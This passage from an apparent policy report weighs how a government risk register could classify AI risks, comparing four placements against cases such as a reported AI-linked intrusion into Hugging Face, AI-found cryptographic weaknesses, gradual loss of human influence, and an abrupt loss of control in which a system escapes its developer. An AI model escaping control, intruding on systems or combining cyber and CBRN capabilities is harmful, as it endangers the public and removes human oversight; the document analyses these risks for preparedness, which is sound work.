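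The last row is the most useful for a government. It makes sense to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence from existing, since hardly anyone wants one. But many people want AI that is good at many tasks, so governments are left to manage its effects.

Chin's historical example of gradual loss of control shows how the two pathways can join. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US shares, which then rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The failure took minutes, but it followed years in which traders gradually handed over to algorithms. Because shares recovered so quickly, the crash is a poor parallel for a permanent loss of influence. Chin assigns no probabilities and gives only one example of each pathway, so officials can use the model to help decide where to act but not how much to spend.

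### Four ways to place the risk

A government could treat AI progress that outpaces safeguards only as a chronic risk, adjust its assessments of existing acute risks to account for it, write standalone emergency scenarios, or create a separate class of risk that officials reassess whenever AI passes a set level of capability. The owners listed in the table are plausible candidates and do not reflect government plans. DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

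| Placement | Owner | What officials would score | What they would miss | What they might count twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic risk only | DSIT | Nothing, under the CRA's present method | Emergencies that need a response plan | Little, since there are no scores to add |
| Modifier of acute risks | The owner of each affected risk | Changes in likelihood and impact | Events with no entry, and many risks rising together | One AI-assisted attack that fits several entries |
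| Standalone scenarios | DSIT, with other departments leading parts of the response | The likelihood and impact of a described event | Slow harm, and events that nobody has described | Damage already in the cyber or CBRN entries |
| Class with capability thresholds | A central team advised by the AI Security Institute | The level of capability and the state of the safeguards | Abilities that tests don't reveal, and harm caused by wide adoption | The same harm, if the class has its own impact score |

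OpenAI has said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the intrusion into Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An entry on chronic risks could mention the incident as an example, but would not cover who should have warned Hugging Face. Existing plans for cyber attacks would help with the repairs, but a standalone scenario fits better because officials could use it to rehearse how a developer detects such an incident, stops the models and alerts the victim.

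Capability thresholds would have helped only if officials had acted on them before the evaluation. OpenAI's announcement about Astra came after the intrusion, so a review triggered by it would have come too late. Incidents should therefore prompt reviews too. According to The Decoder, METR, which evaluates AI models, called for independent investigations after the intrusion. Investigators would ask which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Risk owners could use these early findings to provisionally change a score.

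Anthropic and OpenAI say that the mathematical weaknesses in cryptography have always existed. The danger rose in 2026 because someone found them, although the systems stayed the same. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the companies see no immediate threat to the public, while the US National Security Agency calls the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. These statements are compatible if the danger is small now and grows as other people find the same weaknesses. The companies are withholding their methods, which gives more time to respond, but they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

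Treating AI as a modifier works fairly well here, because stolen data and disabled payment systems are familiar emergencies. But banks, hospitals and government departments may all rely on the same cryptography. If each risk owner raises one score slightly, nobody assesses the chance that many systems become vulnerable in the same week. A standalone scenario could cover that. A capability threshold would be more useful still, because the companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. If developers promptly told officials at that stage, officials could reassess every affected risk before an attack.

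A slow loss of human influence belongs with the chronic risks because it may never produce an emergency. The main difficulty is that no department is responsible for whether people still control the institutions around them. The Treasury deals with taxes, and other departments deal with employment and elections. Officials could start by tracking the share of national income that goes to workers, which Kulveit and colleagues say has stayed at about 60% in the United States for over a century. They could also track how much tax comes from work and how many official decisions a person actually reviews.

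The other placements add little, because a modifier would show the loss of influence only as a weaker response to other emergencies, and a standalone scenario would have no single event to describe. Thresholds based on what a model can do would miss much of the harm, which depends on how widely firms and governments hand over decisions. That could grow for five years while the model stayed the same. Officials would need thresholds for adoption, similar to the sea level measurements that can bring forward work on flood defences. They would also have to avoid counting lost jobs and inequality twice if another entry already covered them.

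An abrupt loss of control has the form of an acute risk, but an emergency response may be of little use. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it, so a response that starts after control is lost would be too late. A reasonable worst-case scenario would therefore have to concentrate on an earlier stage, in which a system has escaped its developer's control but people can still contain it. The police, network operators and cloud companies could practise responding to that scenario. But it would leave out the outcome that most worries many researchers, so readers should not take its score as an estimate of the whole danger.

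Listing this risk only as chronic would be the worst choice, because chronic entries require neither a scenario nor a plan. Modifying the cyber and CBRN entries would cover some of the weapons a hostile AI system might use, but not the possibility that one system could use them all together. Capability thresholds fit best because prevention has to come early. But if only a few weeks separated the threshold from the loss of control, a risk assessment that took months would come too late, so officials would have to decide in advance what happens when a model reaches the threshold.

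### Does AI need a category of its own?

There is a serious argument against giving AI its own category in a risk register. Registers have no entry for electricity or software in general, although both contribute to many disasters, and AI may soon be as widespread. A separate category could also draw money towards preparing for unfamiliar AI disasters and away from ordinary precautions that would help in dozens of emergencies.

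The National Academies' study gives this view some support. Its remedies are better software, faster responses to threats and more information sharing, all of which would be worth having even without AI. Restricting access to the most advanced models may gain time, but the study predicts that long-term security will depend more on resilient systems as AI capabilities spread around the world. Bengio and colleagues also value general resilience, because they expect safeguards to sometimes fail.

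The argument is convincing for most cyber attacks. It is less convincing for an abrupt loss of control, where recovery may be impossible, or for a slow loss of influence, which backup generators would not prevent. It also requires someone to tell the owners of entries in the register when their assumptions are out of date, because a water engineer who owns one entry can't be expected to follow every new AI model.

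Capability thresholds could do that. When a model passed one, the central team would name the affected entries, and their owners would reassess them by a fixed deadline. Harm would be scored only in those entries, so it would not be counted twice. Developers already use such thresholds, as OpenAI did when it initially limited Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. But a company that sets its own threshold and judges its own model has a commercial interest in the result, so the government would need its own tests or independent ones. It would also need to check regularly for abilities the tests had missed.

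Egan and colleagues focus on what a government can do rather than how it classifies AI. They want the US government to get better at knowing what AI systems can do, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents. Their proposals include legal protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, regular exercises with industry, and a review after each serious incident. They also recommend contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, so that officials do not have to invent a policy during a crisis.

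These measures would be useful under any of the four placements. They also suit an uncertain danger, since an exercise costs little compared with banning a technology that turns out to be safe. Egan and colleagues want to avoid heavy regulation, and argue that a disaster could set AI back as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. The measures' weak point is information, because most of the expertise is inside a few companies. The report predicts that voluntary sharing will become less adequate as these companies have more to lose from openness. It advises the government to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and disclosure in case the voluntary system fails.

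The CNAS report proposes that one body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, coordinate work on AI risks across the US government. If the British government did the same, it would have to choose between DSIT, which has the AI Security Institute's testers, and the Cabinet Office, which runs the national risk assessment.
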